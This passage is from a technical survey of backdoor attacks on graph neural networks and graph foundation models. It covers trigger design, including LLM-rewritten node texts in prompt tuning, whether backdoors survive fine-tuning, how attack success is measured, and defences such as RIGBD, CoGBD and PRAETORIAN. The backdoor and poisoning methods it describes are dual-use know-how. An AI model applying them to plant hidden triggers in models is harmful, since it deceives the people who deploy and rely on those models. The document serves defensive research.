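$\delta_0$ is a starting set of features, $p$ has a 1 for each feature to flip, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Starting from $(1,0,0)$, flipping the first and last features gives $(0,0,1)$. During the search, $p$ can take values between 0 and 1, which lets the attacker use gradient descent. A limit on the number of flips keeps the trigger node inconspicuous.

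The crafting attack starts from a finished encoder $f$ and fine-tunes it into a backdoored one, $f'$, by minimising

$$-\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{sim}(f'(v\oplus v_\delta),f'(\tilde v))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{sim}(f'(v),f(v))\big].$$

The first term makes the embedding of a node with the trigger, $v\oplus v_\delta$, resemble those of known members $\tilde v$ of the target class, and the second keeps the embeddings of clean nodes unchanged. This is similar to GTA's attack on pretrained GNNs. The attacker needs a collection of unlabelled nodes and only a few nodes known to belong to the target class.

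In a "natural backdoor", the attacker leaves the encoder unchanged and searches for a trigger node that already moves other nodes towards the target class. This suits cases where users can verify the encoder file with a checksum, a short code that changes if the file is altered. But because a clean model responds to the trigger, this is really an evasion attack with a reusable pattern.

### Pretrained models whose users choose the classes

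GCBA requires the attacker to know the target class in advance, but someone attacking a graph foundation model doesn't know it because users choose their own tasks later. CrossBA, from *Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning* (2024), does not need a target class. It trains the encoder to give all triggered graphs similar representations, far from those of clean graphs. A user's classifier will then tend to put all triggered graphs in one class, but the attacker cannot choose which.

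GFM-BA, the attack in *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models*, gives the attacker a choice. It selects a set of prototypes from the encoder's representations of the pretraining data, each time taking the point farthest from those already chosen, so that the set is likely to cover many future classes. A generator then produces a trigger for any combination of target node and prototype:

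$$x_{ij}^{\mathrm{tri}}=\mathrm{MLP}([x_i\,\Vert\,e_j]).$$

The input is the target node's features $x_i$ joined to the prototype $e_j$, and the output is the features of three fully connected trigger nodes. Training moves the triggered node's representation towards $e_j$ while keeping the trigger's features similar to the node's own. After a user has deployed the model, the attacker tries a few prototypes and keeps one that produces the desired class. These trials replace the label, so the attacker must be able to see some effect of the model's predictions, such as a change in a public ranking.

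The experiments pretrained each model on all but one of five datasets and adapted it to the remaining one with five labelled nodes per class. These are the ASRs for a model called GCOPE:

| Dataset | Classes | CrossBA, any one class | CrossBA, chosen class | GFM-BA, any one class | GFM-BA, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 100% | 14.3% | 100% | 90.4% |
| PubMed | 3 | 100% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
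| Photo | 8 | 74.0% | 9.3% | 93.2% | 84.5% |
| Computers | 10 | 79.8% | 8.0% | 94.4% | 78.5% |

CrossBA's figure for a chosen class is exactly its other figure divided by the number of classes, because CrossBA works for one class and fails for the rest, and the table averages over all classes. An attacker who would accept any wrong answer would gain much less from GFM-BA than the chosen-class columns suggest.

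The GFM-BA paper gives the attacker full control of pretraining, but the attack never changes the encoder. It looks for what the paper calls latent backdoor logic in a clean model, so clean accuracy does not suffer. By the stricter definition, GFM-BA is therefore an evasion attack, like GCBA's natural backdoor. The paper criticizes CrossBA as an evasion attack because its attacker can't choose the class, but CrossBA does train its trigger into the model.

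### A backdoor in a prompt

In prompt tuning, the user trains only the prompt and leaves the pretrained model frozen. GraphCLIP, which combines a graph encoder with a language model, classifies a node by comparing the node's representation with written descriptions of the classes. Its prompt is a vector that the model adds to every node's features.

DTGBA, the attack in *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors*, trains such a prompt on both clean samples and triggered samples that carry the target label. The attacker cannot set node features directly because the model computes them from text. Instead, a large language model slightly rewrites the target node's text, and a generator links that node to others whose texts come from a pool of real texts.

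With three trigger nodes and five labelled examples per class, DTGBA's ASR ranged from 86% to 98% on four datasets. On Cora, its ASR was 94.4% and clean accuracy was 68.9%, compared with 70.7% for a clean prompt. Adapted versions of GTA and UGBA reached ASRs of 71.0% and 66.2% and reduced clean accuracy to 56.8% and 38.3%. However, these versions could not optimise the trigger nodes' features, on which both attacks rely. On a second model, G2P2, UGBA did nearly as well as DTGBA, with ASRs of at least 95.7% on three datasets.

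Part of DTGBA's success does not depend on the backdoor. A text classifier trained on clean data assigned 39% of the rewritten texts from Cora to the target class, but only 9% of those from CiteSeer.

The backdoor also carried over to new data with the same classes. A prompt trained on Cora had an ASR of 89.0% on CiteSeer. Its clean accuracy was 63.4%, about one point below that of a clean prompt.

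### One poisoned dataset for several ways of training

Triggers designed for ordinary supervised training transfer poorly to models trained in other ways. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* reports that DPGBA's ASR on Pubmed was 92.6% on a supervised attention network but 19.6% on a prompt-tuned model. UGBA's ASR fell from 92.5% to 38.2%.

The paper's own attack, CP-GBA, starts from real data. It samples small subgraphs around members of the target class, groups them by their representations, and keeps a typical one from each group. Each poisoned node gets the trigger whose nodes resemble it most. The attacker then refines the triggers in a loop like UGBA's, except that the surrogate includes a trainable prompt. These are the ASRs without a defence, averaged over supervised, contrastive and prompt-tuned victims:

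| Dataset | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | CP-GBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 50% | 63% | 44% | 96% |
| Pubmed | 68% | 70% | 67% | 96% |
| Facebook | 41% | 65% | 48% | 94% |
| OGB-arxiv | 24% | 70% | 73% | 92% |

CP-GBA still uses false labels. In the contrastive learning tests, the victim trains an encoder without labels, but then trains a classifier on the poisoned graph, where the triggered nodes have the target label. The prompt tuning tests also favour the attacker somewhat, because the attacker and victim both use an encoder pretrained on Cora.

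The evidence that the triggers transfer because of prompt learning is weaker. In the ablation on Cora, two prompt methods gave ASRs of about 95%, compared with 90% to 92% for contrastive methods and 81% to 84% for supervised ones, but a third prompt method gave only 73.8%. Clean accuracy was about 32% to 36% for the prompt methods and 76% to 83% for the others. The attacker's choice of surrogate should not change the clean accuracy of a separately trained victim this much, so it is unclear which models the table describes.

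The theoretical argument has a gap too. According to the argument, for any graph there is another "bridge graph" to which the encoder gives whatever representation the attacker wants. The proof then equates this bridge graph with the original graph plus a trigger, without justification. Even if a bridge graph exists, it could be completely different from the original, so the theorem doesn't prove that a small trigger is enough.

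### Does the backdoor survive the user's own tuning?

Several of these papers retrained part of the model on clean data and measured the ASR again.

| Attack and test | What the clean data retrained | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-GDBA, MUTAG, 4 trigger nodes, 20% attackers | The whole model | 85% | 84% |
| Opt-GDBA, MUTAG, 5 trigger nodes, 30% attackers | The whole model | 94% | 65% |
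| CrossBA, Photo | The encoder | 96.8% | 87.4% |
| GFM-BA, Photo | The encoder | 100% | 96.0% |
| GTA, adapted to prompts, Cora | The prompt | 67.7% | 17.0% |
| DTGBA, Cora | The prompt | 92.9% | 55.7% |

For Opt-GDBA, the retraining consisted of 200 more federated rounds on clean graphs only. With triggers of three or four nodes, the ASR fell little on any of the six datasets. With five-node triggers and 30% attackers, it fell by 14 to 32 points, although the attack had been strongest in most of these cases before retraining. Yang, Li and colleagues do not explain the difference.

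GFM-BA is designed to make its triggers depend on parameters that tuning hardly changes. It mixes pretraining graphs to imitate future tasks, and uses these to estimate which parameters are most sensitive. It then randomly disturbs those parameters while training the generator, which favours triggers that still work after the parameters change. This seems to help on the Photo dataset, but on Computers with the same model, GFM-BA lost 1.4 points and CrossBA only 0.6. The test was mild for both attacks because the user had only five labelled nodes per class and a low learning rate. It also counted any consistent wrong class as a success, so it does not show whether a class chosen by the attacker survives tuning.

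A backdoor in a prompt is much less likely to survive retraining than one in a large encoder, because the user retrains all the parameters that hold it, whereas most of the encoder's parameters barely change. Retraining the prompt on ten clean examples per class cut DTGBA's ASR to 55.7% on Cora and from 95.3% to 49.9% on CiteSeer. Some of the remaining success on Cora may come from the rewritten text, which can mislead even a clean classifier. Retraining also raised clean accuracy on Cora from 68.0% to 73.7%, which gives users a good reason to do it.

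An improved version, DTGBA++, adds random noise to the prompt and removes random nodes and links during the attacker's training, so that the backdoor still works after later changes. With the strongest noise tested, the ASR after tuning was 72.8% on Cora and 89.5% on CiteSeer.

Tuning offers no such protection against CP-GBA, because the user tunes on the poisoned graph. Even if the encoder was pretrained on clean data and has no backdoor, training a prompt and classifier for it on that graph can introduce one.

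## What happens at activation, and how is success measured?

The attacker activates the backdoor after the victim has finished training the model. The model's parameters are then fixed, so the attacker can alter only the input. How much work this takes depends on the task and on whether the attacker controls the graph or node that the model will classify.

### Inserting the trigger

In graph classification, the attacker usually submits a graph of their own. To activate the random trigger of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker picks nodes at random and replaces the links among them, as they did in the training graphs. This takes no knowledge of the victim's model. On the Twitter data, the ASR was 82%, 81% and 84% for three kinds of GNN. The attacker doesn't need to keep the original pattern, because new random patterns work almost as well. Clean accuracy is also nearly the same, at 66% with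 random patterns and 67% with a fixed one.

To activate the backdoor on a node that joins the graph after training, the attacker attaches trigger nodes to it. With UGBA, the attacker passes the new node's features through the trained generator and links the resulting trigger to the node. Dai and colleagues contrast this with attacks that search for the best links to add or delete for every target. The computation needed for that search grows with the square of the number of nodes, and OGB-arxiv has about 14 billion pairs of nodes.

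*Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* writes the altered graph as

$$A'=\begin{pmatrix}A&C^\top\\C&B\end{pmatrix},\qquad X'=\begin{pmatrix}X\\F\end{pmatrix}.$$

The original tables $A$ and $X$ do not change. $B$ holds the links among the trigger nodes, $C$ holds the links between the trigger nodes and the existing nodes, and $F$ holds the trigger nodes' features. In the network of accounts P, Q and R, adding one trigger node with feature 10 and linking it to P gives $B=(0)$, $C=(1\;\,0\;\,0)$ and $F=(10)$.

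The attacker may not control a target that is already in the graph. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* assumes that the attacker can only create accounts, edit their profiles and make connections, as an ordinary user can. Under this assumption, a subgraph trigger in a graph with several node types requires several accounts of different types, each with the right features and links.

The paper's own attack, HGBA, needs much less. Its trigger is a connection to one particular node, which the attacker selects before training. In a cryptocurrency network, for example, two users might be connected if they use the same smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The attacker can activate the backdoor for their own account by using a contract that the trigger account already uses. To get another person's account misclassified, the attacker copies the trigger account and connects the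 copy to the victim. On ACM, a citation network, these two methods had attack success rates between 72% and 100% across six models.

Another weakness of generated triggers is that they depend on node features that may change before the attacker finishes building the trigger. In the HGBA experiments, adding noise to the features of test nodes and their neighbours sharply reduced the ASRs of GTA and UGBA. The ASRs of random triggers fell only slightly in most cases, because these triggers don't depend on the target.

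### How far a trigger reaches

A trigger node, like any other node, can influence only nodes up to K links away in a K-layer model. The table shows how this limit affects account P in the two-layer example, with a single trigger node whose feature is 10.

| Trigger node linked to | Distance from P | P after two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 9 |
| P | 1 link | 17.1 |
| Q | 2 links | 12.5 |
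| R | 3 links | 9 |

When the trigger node is linked to R, its feature reaches R in the first layer and Q in the second, and it would need a third layer to reach P. A GCN is a slight exception because it scales each message by the number of links both nodes have. The extra link would change the weight of R's message to Q, and therefore P's value, but the trigger node's features would still not reach P.

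If the model has two layers, an attacker who attaches a chain of three trigger nodes to a target therefore gains little or nothing from the third. The trigger can also affect the target's neighbours. Linking the trigger node to P raises Q from 11.3 to 15.1, so activating a backdoor on one node can change the predictions for others. In graph classification, distance matters less because the model pools the representations of all the nodes.

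### Does the backdoor cause the error?

A triggered input can also end up in the target class because the model would have misclassified it anyway, or because the trigger misleads any model. Zhang and colleagues ran the test that separated these effects on Twitter on two other datasets as well. The table gives the share of test graphs from other classes that ended up in the target class, depending on where the researchers had inserted triggers:

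| Dataset | No triggers | Training graphs only | Test graphs only | Both (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 19% | 28% | 24% | 82% |
| Bitcoin | 40% | 45% | 51% | 78% |
| COLLAB | 25% | 37% | 52% | 75% |

When only the test graphs contain triggers, the model has been trained on clean data. The triggers' success rate against this model is 29% of the backdoored model's ASR on Twitter, 65% on Bitcoin and 69% on COLLAB. The clean detector on Bitcoin was weak and already passed 40% of illicit transactions as legitimate.

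Zhang and colleagues explain that triggers in either place make the model less accurate. With two classes, every additional error on a graph from the non-target class puts that graph in the target class. COLLAB has three classes, but the target class is the largest, with 1,589 of the 3,321 training graphs, and the model tends to misclassify graphs into it.

The same figures show how much poisoning strengthens the response to the trigger. On Twitter, adding the trigger to test graphs raised the rate by 5 points for the clean model and 54 for the poisoned one, a difference of 49 points. The difference was 22 points on Bitcoin (11 against 33) and only 11 on COLLAB (27 against 38). Unlike on Twitter, most of the trigger's effect on COLLAB therefore doesn't depend on a backdoor, and an attacker could have achieved much of it without touching the training data.

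### The same test for generated triggers

This comparison matters even more for triggers from a generator, because the attacker optimises them to change a model's predictions. But the main results tables for UGBA, HGBA and PRAETORIAN give only the clean model's accuracy, not how often it assigns triggered nodes to the target class. Research on images offers an example of the missing test. In one experiment, *BadEncoder* (2021), an attack on pretrained image encoders, had an ASR of 99.7%, compared with 10.4% for the same trigger without a backdoor, which is about what guessing would give with the task's ten classes.

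For graphs, the evidence is indirect. With 80 poisoned nodes in OGB-arxiv, SBA's random triggers had an ASR below 0.1%. They evidently do almost nothing to a clean model on this dataset, so their success with 2,400 poisoned nodes must come from the backdoor. GTA had an ASR of 37.4% with 80 poisoned nodes, and it isn't clear how much of that depended on the poison. GFM-BA, which leaves the encoder unchanged, shows that a generated trigger can work without a backdoor.

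Yang, Tang and colleagues came closest to running a control when they trained a model on a clean graph and tested it on a graph with triggers from a version of DPGBA adapted to their defence. Clean accuracy was 66.2%, apparently on Cora, where a clean model normally scores about 84%. The triggers clearly disturbed a model that had never seen them, but the result doesn't show how many triggered nodes the model assigned to the target class.

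Dai and colleagues' comparison of UGBA with the evasion attacks TDGIA and AGIA is also relevant here. These are the ASRs for each of the three protected models:

| Dataset | Model | TDGIA | AGIA | UGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | GCN with dissimilar links removed | 77.0% | 77.2% | 99.9% |
| Flickr | RobustGCN | 78.6% | 78.6% | 99.2% |
| Flickr | GNNGuard | 55.7% | 56.0% | 99.9% |
| OGB-arxiv | GCN with dissimilar links removed | 66.2% | 66.3% | 94.1% |
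| OGB-arxiv | RobustGCN | 73.9% | 74.0% | 95.4% |
| OGB-arxiv | GNNGuard | 42.3% | 42.6% | 96.9% |

UGBA beats the better evasion attack by 21 to 54 points. The lead is largest against GNNGuard, which gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes, so part of the lead probably comes from UGBA's trigger nodes being more similar to the nodes they attach to. Testing UGBA's own triggers on a clean model would show how much of the lead comes from poisoning. The evasion attacks reach a fairly high ASR without a backdoor, even against protected models.

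### What counts as a success

Papers calculate the ASR over different sets of inputs. Zhang and colleagues insert the trigger into every test graph whose true class is not the target. Yang, Tang and colleagues insert triggers into half the test nodes, then leave out those that belong to the target class. Dai and colleagues also use half the test nodes, but they don't mention leaving any out when they describe the protocol.

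Including members of the target class can inflate the result. If they make up a share $q$ of the triggered inputs, and the model assigns a share $s$ of them to the target class, the reported rate is

$$(1-q)\,\mathrm{ASR}+q\,s.$$

With two equally common classes, an ASR of 40% and $s=90\%$, the paper would report 65%.

Leaving them out solves this problem, but the model still gets some of the remaining inputs wrong without a trigger. On Twitter, the backdoored model passed 28% of the fake accounts as genuine without the trigger and 82% with it. The trigger therefore changed the outcome for at least 75% of the accounts that the model would otherwise have caught (54 of 72 percentage points). The same calculation gives at least 60% for both Bitcoin and COLLAB. These figures better estimate what an attacker gains by activating the backdoor, although an attacker would get part of that gain on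 a clean model too.

### Many triggers in one graph

In node classification, the usual test attaches triggers to many nodes at once, whereas a real attacker might target a single account. Nodes influence their neighbours, so a test node can pick up signals from other nodes' triggers as well as its own.

*Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* measured this effect by varying the share of test nodes with triggers, from one node at a time to all of them. As the share increased, the ASR rose or fell steadily, depending on the attack and the model. The paper suggests that nearby triggers sometimes reinforce one another and sometimes send conflicting signals. A test with many triggers can therefore overstate or understate the ASR when only one node has a trigger.

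The researchers solve this by attaching one trigger, recording the prediction, and removing the trigger before moving on to the next node. On ACM, this means testing 2,117 nodes separately. The single-trigger figure is the right one for an attacker with one target, but someone running a large ring of fake accounts would insert many triggers at once. The experiments used graphs with several types of node, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary citation networks.

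The problem can also affect clean accuracy, which Yang, Tang and colleagues measure on the half of the test nodes that have no triggers. If the triggers on the other half are still in the graph, they can affect the model's predictions for these clean nodes. For a clean node with three neighbours in the test graph, the chance that at least one neighbour has a trigger would be seven in eight.

### Does clean accuracy stay the same?

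Attack papers often describe the loss of clean accuracy as negligible. We can check this on four datasets using the results that Yang, Tang and colleagues obtained without any defence. Each cell gives the ASR, followed by the change in clean accuracy, in percentage points, from a model trained on the clean graph.

| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | 49.8% / –0.1 | 28.6% / 0.0 | 90.0% / –0.1 | 47.3% / +0.9 |
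| GTA | 97.9% / –7.7 | 94.5% / –3.1 | 100% / –0.3 | 93.7% / –2.4 |
| UGBA | 94.1% / –4.4 | 91.8% / –2.9 | 100% / –2.0 | 99.0% / +0.9 |
| DPGBA | 94.4% / –3.0 | 95.2% / –1.8 | 91.7% / +0.4 | 92.3% / +0.7 |

GTA caused the largest drop in accuracy, from 83.6% to 75.9% on Cora. On Cora and Pubmed, every attack with a high ASR lowered accuracy, and only the much less successful SBA left it unchanged. The average drop over all sixteen cases, 1.6 points, does not show this pattern. On OGB-arxiv, UGBA and DPGBA had high ASRs without lowering accuracy. The Flickr results are less clear because the clean model's accuracy varied between 42.9% and 45.3%.

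Accuracy also fell more under more successful attacks in other experiments. In *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), accuracy on Cora was 84.1% under an attack with an ASR of 52% and 75.2% under one with an ASR of 100%. Accuracy was lower under the second attack on all six datasets, by 1.1 to 8.9 points. The most extreme losses were with DPGBA on the ACM network, where three of the models had accuracies of 52% to 61%, compared with about 91% to 92% for clean models. Anyone who tested those three models would have noticed the drop.

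But some attacks come close to the claim. Sun and colleagues report that their link-prediction attack lowered accuracy by less than one point and reached ASRs above 89%. On Cora, Dai and colleagues measured an ASR of 90.3% for GTA and an accuracy of 82.9%, compared with 83.1% for a clean model. In one set of tests in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, GTA changed accuracy by at most one point, but its ASR was only 48%.

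The two results for GTA on Cora are hard to reconcile, since both groups poisoned 10 nodes with three-node triggers. Yang, Tang and colleagues tuned each attack for strong performance, which may have favoured a high ASR over accuracy. The choice of victim model doesn't explain the gap, because accuracy was between 75.2% and 75.9% on all three architectures they tried.

Triggers in the test graph could be another cause. The clean-trained model that scored 66.2% was trained without false labels, so its drop in accuracy must have come from the triggers around the test nodes. The results for different trigger sizes fit this explanation. When Yang, Tang and colleagues enlarged DPGBA's trigger on Cora from one node to five, accuracy fell from 83.0% to 79.3% while the ASR rose from 74.8% to 97.3%. Additional false labels can't explain the drop, because the number of poisoned nodes stayed at 10.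 However, larger triggers in the training graph could also have affected what the model learned. Measuring clean accuracy with no triggers in the test graph would show whether the triggers there lower it.

A small change in overall accuracy can hide a larger shift towards the target class. On Twitter, accuracy fell by two points, or about 10 more errors on the 494 test accounts. But the share of fake accounts that passed as genuine without a trigger rose from 19% to 28%, which is about 22 more accounts. The overall drop was smaller because the backdoored model must have made about 12 fewer errors on genuine accounts.

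### Evidence from outside research

The 2025 survey by Yang and colleagues describes backdoors as a threat known only from research and gives a hypothetical example of an attack on traffic control. The attacker adds eight evenly spaced groups of fictitious vehicles, which reappear every two minutes, to the training data and labels the congested road as free-flowing. Later, the attacker sends the same pattern through compromised roadside sensors or fake vehicle messages. The system then shortens the green light, and traffic builds up at the junction.

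In the GTA, UGBA and DPGBA experiments, researchers could insert any trigger into existing datasets. These experiments don't show whether an attacker could get poisoned data into a company's training set, keep access until the model was in use, and then create the trigger in a live system. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no attacks have happened, because a single successful activation looks like an ordinary classification error.

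## At which stage can a defender stop the attack?

A defender can remove the poison before training, keep the model from learning it, or block the trigger once the model is in use. The first two options require access to the training data, so they suit a victim who trains a model on a contributor's graph. Someone who downloads a finished model can only repair it or change how it processes inputs.

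### Filtering the graph before training

The simplest filter relies on homophily. Dai and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the two nodes at the ends of each link in OGB-arxiv, then deleted the 10% of links with the lowest similarity. A stricter version also discarded the labels of the nodes at both ends of a deleted link, because some of those labels might come from the attacker. These are the ASRs with 2,400 poisoned nodes:

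| Attack | No defence | Links deleted | Links and labels deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBA-Samp | 61.0% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| SBA-Gen | 70.8% | 31.2% | 15.3% |
| GTA | 94.8% | 1.4% | 0.04% |

GTA's training does not keep its trigger nodes similar to their neighbours, so the filter finds their links easily. However, using the filter as a precaution can lower accuracy. On a graph without any poison, deleting the links it flagged reduced accuracy from 65.5% to 62.2%.

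UGBA's trigger nodes resemble the nodes they attach to, so they get past this filter. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that the filter lowered UGBA's ASR on OGB-arxiv only from 98.8% to 93.1%. An outlier filter, which removes the nodes that an autoencoder reconstructs worst, cut UGBA's ASR to 0.01% but left DPGBA's at 93.3%.

Other groups got very different results with the same filters. The table gives attack success rates from the tests of three newer defences: RIGBD (Zhang, Lin and colleagues), CoGBD (Pan and colleagues) and PRAETORIAN (Yang, Tang and colleagues).

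| Filter | Attack | Dataset | RIGBD tests | CoGBD tests | PRAETORIAN tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar links | GTA | Cora | 17.6% | 20.6% | 58.4% |
| Dissimilar links | UGBA | OGB-arxiv | 93.1% | 92.7% | 99.4% |
| Dissimilar links | DPGBA | Cora | 91.8% | 20.8% | 91.7% |
| Dissimilar links | DPGBA | OGB-arxiv | 90.5% | 0.2% | 90.9% |
| Outliers | GTA | Cora | 0.04% | 59.6% | 98.5% |
| Outliers | UGBA | Cora | 0.03% | 0.0% | 57.4% |
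| Outliers | DPGBA | Cora | 94.3% | 94.1% | 94.2% |

In the PRAETORIAN tests, the filters ran only on the training graph. A defender can also run them on the test graph, where they may remove a trigger even if the model has learned to respond to it. This could explain why the filters did so much worse against GTA in the PRAETORIAN tests. It doesn't explain why the CoGBD tests disagree with the other two sets of tests about how well deleting dissimilar links works against DPGBA. All three agree that DPGBA gets past the outlier filter. Ding and colleagues' tests of SPEAR agree with the CoGBD tests about deleting dissimilar links.

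### Finding nodes that depend on a trigger

RIGBD does not assume that a trigger looks unusual. A backdoored model assigns a poisoned node to the target class because of the trigger, so deleting the link to the trigger should change the prediction sharply. Deleting one of a clean node's links should matter much less. The defence has five steps:

1. Train a GCN on the poisoned graph, using layers that combine the neighbours' features but leave out the node's own.
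2. Delete each link with probability $\beta$, record the model's predictions, and restore the links. Repeat this $K$ times.
3. Give each labelled node a score for how much its predictions changed.
4. Sort the nodes by score. Take the top node's label as the target class, and go down the list until two nodes in a row have other labels. The nodes above that point are the suspects.
5. Train a new model that learns the other nodes' labels as usual but lowers the probability of the target class for the suspects.

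The score compares the prediction $p_i$ on the full graph with the prediction $p_i^k$ in round $k$:

$$s(i)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}(p_i,p_i^k),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p,q)=\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal. Suppose there are two classes, and a poisoned node's probability of being in the target class falls from 0.95 to 0.05 when it loses its trigger. The divergence is then 2.65. If a clean node's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the divergence is only 0.017. The main experiments used $K=20$ and $\beta=0.5$, so a trigger with one link would be missing in about ten rounds. The poisoned node's score would be about 26.5 and the clean node's about 0.3.

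A defender could instead delete the links one at a time, but this fails if a trigger has two links to the node, because the second keeps the trigger connected. Random deletion removes all $m$ links of a trigger in an average of $K\beta^m$ of its $K$ rounds. With $K=20$ and $\beta=0.5$, that is five rounds for two links and 2.5 for three. Random deletion is also much faster, taking 0.09 seconds for ten rounds on OGB-arxiv, compared with 42.6 seconds for deleting links one at a time.

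The first model leaves out each node's own features. If it included them, they would have more influence on the node's prediction whenever the node lost neighbours, so predictions for clean nodes would shift too. With ten rounds and UGBA as the attack, poisoned nodes scored an average of 12.7 on Cora and 10.7 on OGB-arxiv, while clean nodes with one to three links averaged between 0.5 and 0.8. The gap was smaller on Texas, a small network with low homophily, where poisoned nodes averaged 4.1 and clean ones up to 1.5.

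Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested RIGBD against GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on six datasets, and the attack success rate never exceeded 0.34%. The defence lowered accuracy on clean graphs by at most 0.6 points. RIGBD is meant for attacks that use false labels. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned node already belongs to the target class, so its prediction may not change when the trigger is removed.

### Triggers without links

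SPEAR alters a few features of existing nodes and adds no links, so RIGBD has no trigger link to delete. RIGBD's first model can also barely respond to such a trigger, because its layers leave out a node's own features. A change to those features can affect the node's prediction only by passing to a neighbour and back. Pan and colleagues confirmed that deleting links changed the predictions for SPEAR's poisoned nodes no more than for clean ones.

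CoGBD, their own defence, looks for nodes whose features do not fit their surroundings, following the homophily argument in their theory. It trains an autoencoder on the poisoned graph to reconstruct both the features $x_i$ of each node and the combined features $m_i$ of its neighbours. The error for a node is

$$e_i=\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert m_i-\hat m_i\rVert^2+\beta\lVert x_i-\hat m_i\rVert^2,$$

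where the hats mark the reconstructions, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The last term is large when a node differs from the neighbourhood that the autoencoder expects. By default, the defender treats the 3% of nodes with the largest errors as suspects. CoGBD cuts all links to the unlabelled suspects, which may be trigger nodes. It keeps the labelled ones but trains the final model to be less confident in their labels.

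Treating a fixed 3% of nodes as suspects can flag too many or too few. The attack on OGB-arxiv involves 565 poisoned nodes and 1,695 trigger nodes, but 3% of the poisoned training graph is about 4,100 nodes, so at least 1,800 of the suspects are clean. On Cora, the attack involves 160 nodes, but 3% is only about 69. CoGBD therefore weights each node during training by how suspicious its error is. Without these weights, accuracy on OGB-arxiv fell by another 1.8 to 4.6 points, depending on the attack.

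The published formula for the suspicion score appears to have the wrong sign:

$$s_i=\sigma\left(-\frac{e_i-\mu_e}{\tau\sigma_e}\right).$$

Here $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors, $\tau$ sets how sharply the score changes, and $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Pan and colleagues write that a higher score means a more suspicious node. But with $\tau=1$, a node whose error is two standard deviations above the mean gets a score of 0.12, when it would get 0.88 without the minus sign.

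The results against SPEAR were much better than RIGBD's:

| Dataset | ASR without defence | ASR with RIGBD | ASR with CoGBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 97.3% | 62.3% | 0.0% |
| Pubmed | 92.8% | 90.0% | 7.3% |
| Flickr | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| OGB-arxiv | 96.6% | 96.6% | 0.0% |

CoGBD also kept the ASRs of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA below 3% on all four datasets. Homophily probably doesn't fully explain this, since SPEAR's poisoned nodes on Flickr had nearly the same average homophily as clean nodes. The other parts of the reconstruction error evidently matter too, because leaving out the term for the neighbours' features raised DPGBA's ASR on OGB-arxiv from 0.1% to 78.5%.

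All four attacks are older than CoGBD, so none of them was designed to evade it. An obvious next test would be to try CoGBD against a trigger that leaves homophily unchanged.

### Two scores and unlearning

PRAETORIAN looks for trigger nodes as well as poisoned ones. It gives every node two scores, which reflect its theory that a trigger needs either many nodes or a few strong ones.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the poisoned graph. Hide one node's features, run the classifier again, and measure how much the predictions for the node's neighbours change. This is the external-influence score.
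2. Train an autoencoder that reconstructs a node's hidden features from its surroundings. The internal-correlation score is high when the reconstruction is accurate.
3. Combine the scores and spread them along the links, so that labelled nodes next to high-scoring trigger nodes get high scores too.
4. Sort the labelled nodes and look for a clear gap between a small high-scoring group and the rest. If there is none, stop and keep the ordinary model.
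5. Keep only suspects that share a label with at least four others, then search around them for trigger nodes.
6. Train a new model on the graph without the suspected nodes, and at the same time train it not to predict the target class for those nodes when their triggers are in place.

The second score is the inverse of $(1-\cos(x_i,x_i'))^3$, where $x_i'$ is the reconstruction. A cosine similarity of 0.9 gives a score of 1,000, and one of 0.5 gives 8.

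PRAETORIAN flags nodes that are easy to reconstruct, whereas CoGBD and the outlier filter flag nodes that are hard to reconstruct. Both can work because they measure different things. PRAETORIAN hides a node's features before reconstructing them, so a trigger node can have a small error if the trigger nodes around it make its features predictable. CoGBD doesn't hide the features, and the same node has a large error if its features are rare in the rest of the graph.

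Yang, Tang and colleagues tested four attacks (SBA, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA) on each of four datasets. The average attack success rate was 85.0% without a defence, 55.4% with RIGBD and 0.55% with PRAETORIAN. Average accuracy with PRAETORIAN was 68.8%, compared with 69.5% for models trained on clean graphs. PRAETORIAN detected 95% of the poisoned nodes and 91% of the trigger nodes, and over 98% of the nodes it flagged in each group were correctly identified.

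Neither score alone was enough to stop every attack. On OGB-arxiv, GTA still had an attack success rate of 96.0% when the defence used only the internal correlation score. When it used only the external influence score, UGBA's success rate was 99.1% and DPGBA's was 92.7%.

The method is slow. Calculating the scores took 1,560 seconds on OGB-arxiv, although the researchers describe a faster version that updates only the part of the graph near each hidden node. The fifth step could also miss an attack that poisoned fewer than five nodes, because they would never form a large enough group. The experiments poisoned at least ten nodes.

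### Why do the results for RIGBD disagree?

Zhang, Lin and colleagues reported ASRs of at most 0.03% for RIGBD on the four datasets that all three groups used. The other two groups got these results:

| Attack | Dataset | ASR with RIGBD, CoGBD tests | ASR with RIGBD, PRAETORIAN tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | Cora | 9.7% | 57.7% |
| GTA | Pubmed | 2.3% | 77.9% |
| GTA | Flickr | 0.0% | 44.7% |
| GTA | OGB-arxiv | 0.0% | 94.6% |
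| UGBA | Cora | 13.2% | 92.5% |
| UGBA | Pubmed | 11.8% | 95.5% |
| UGBA | Flickr | 0.0% | 0.0% |
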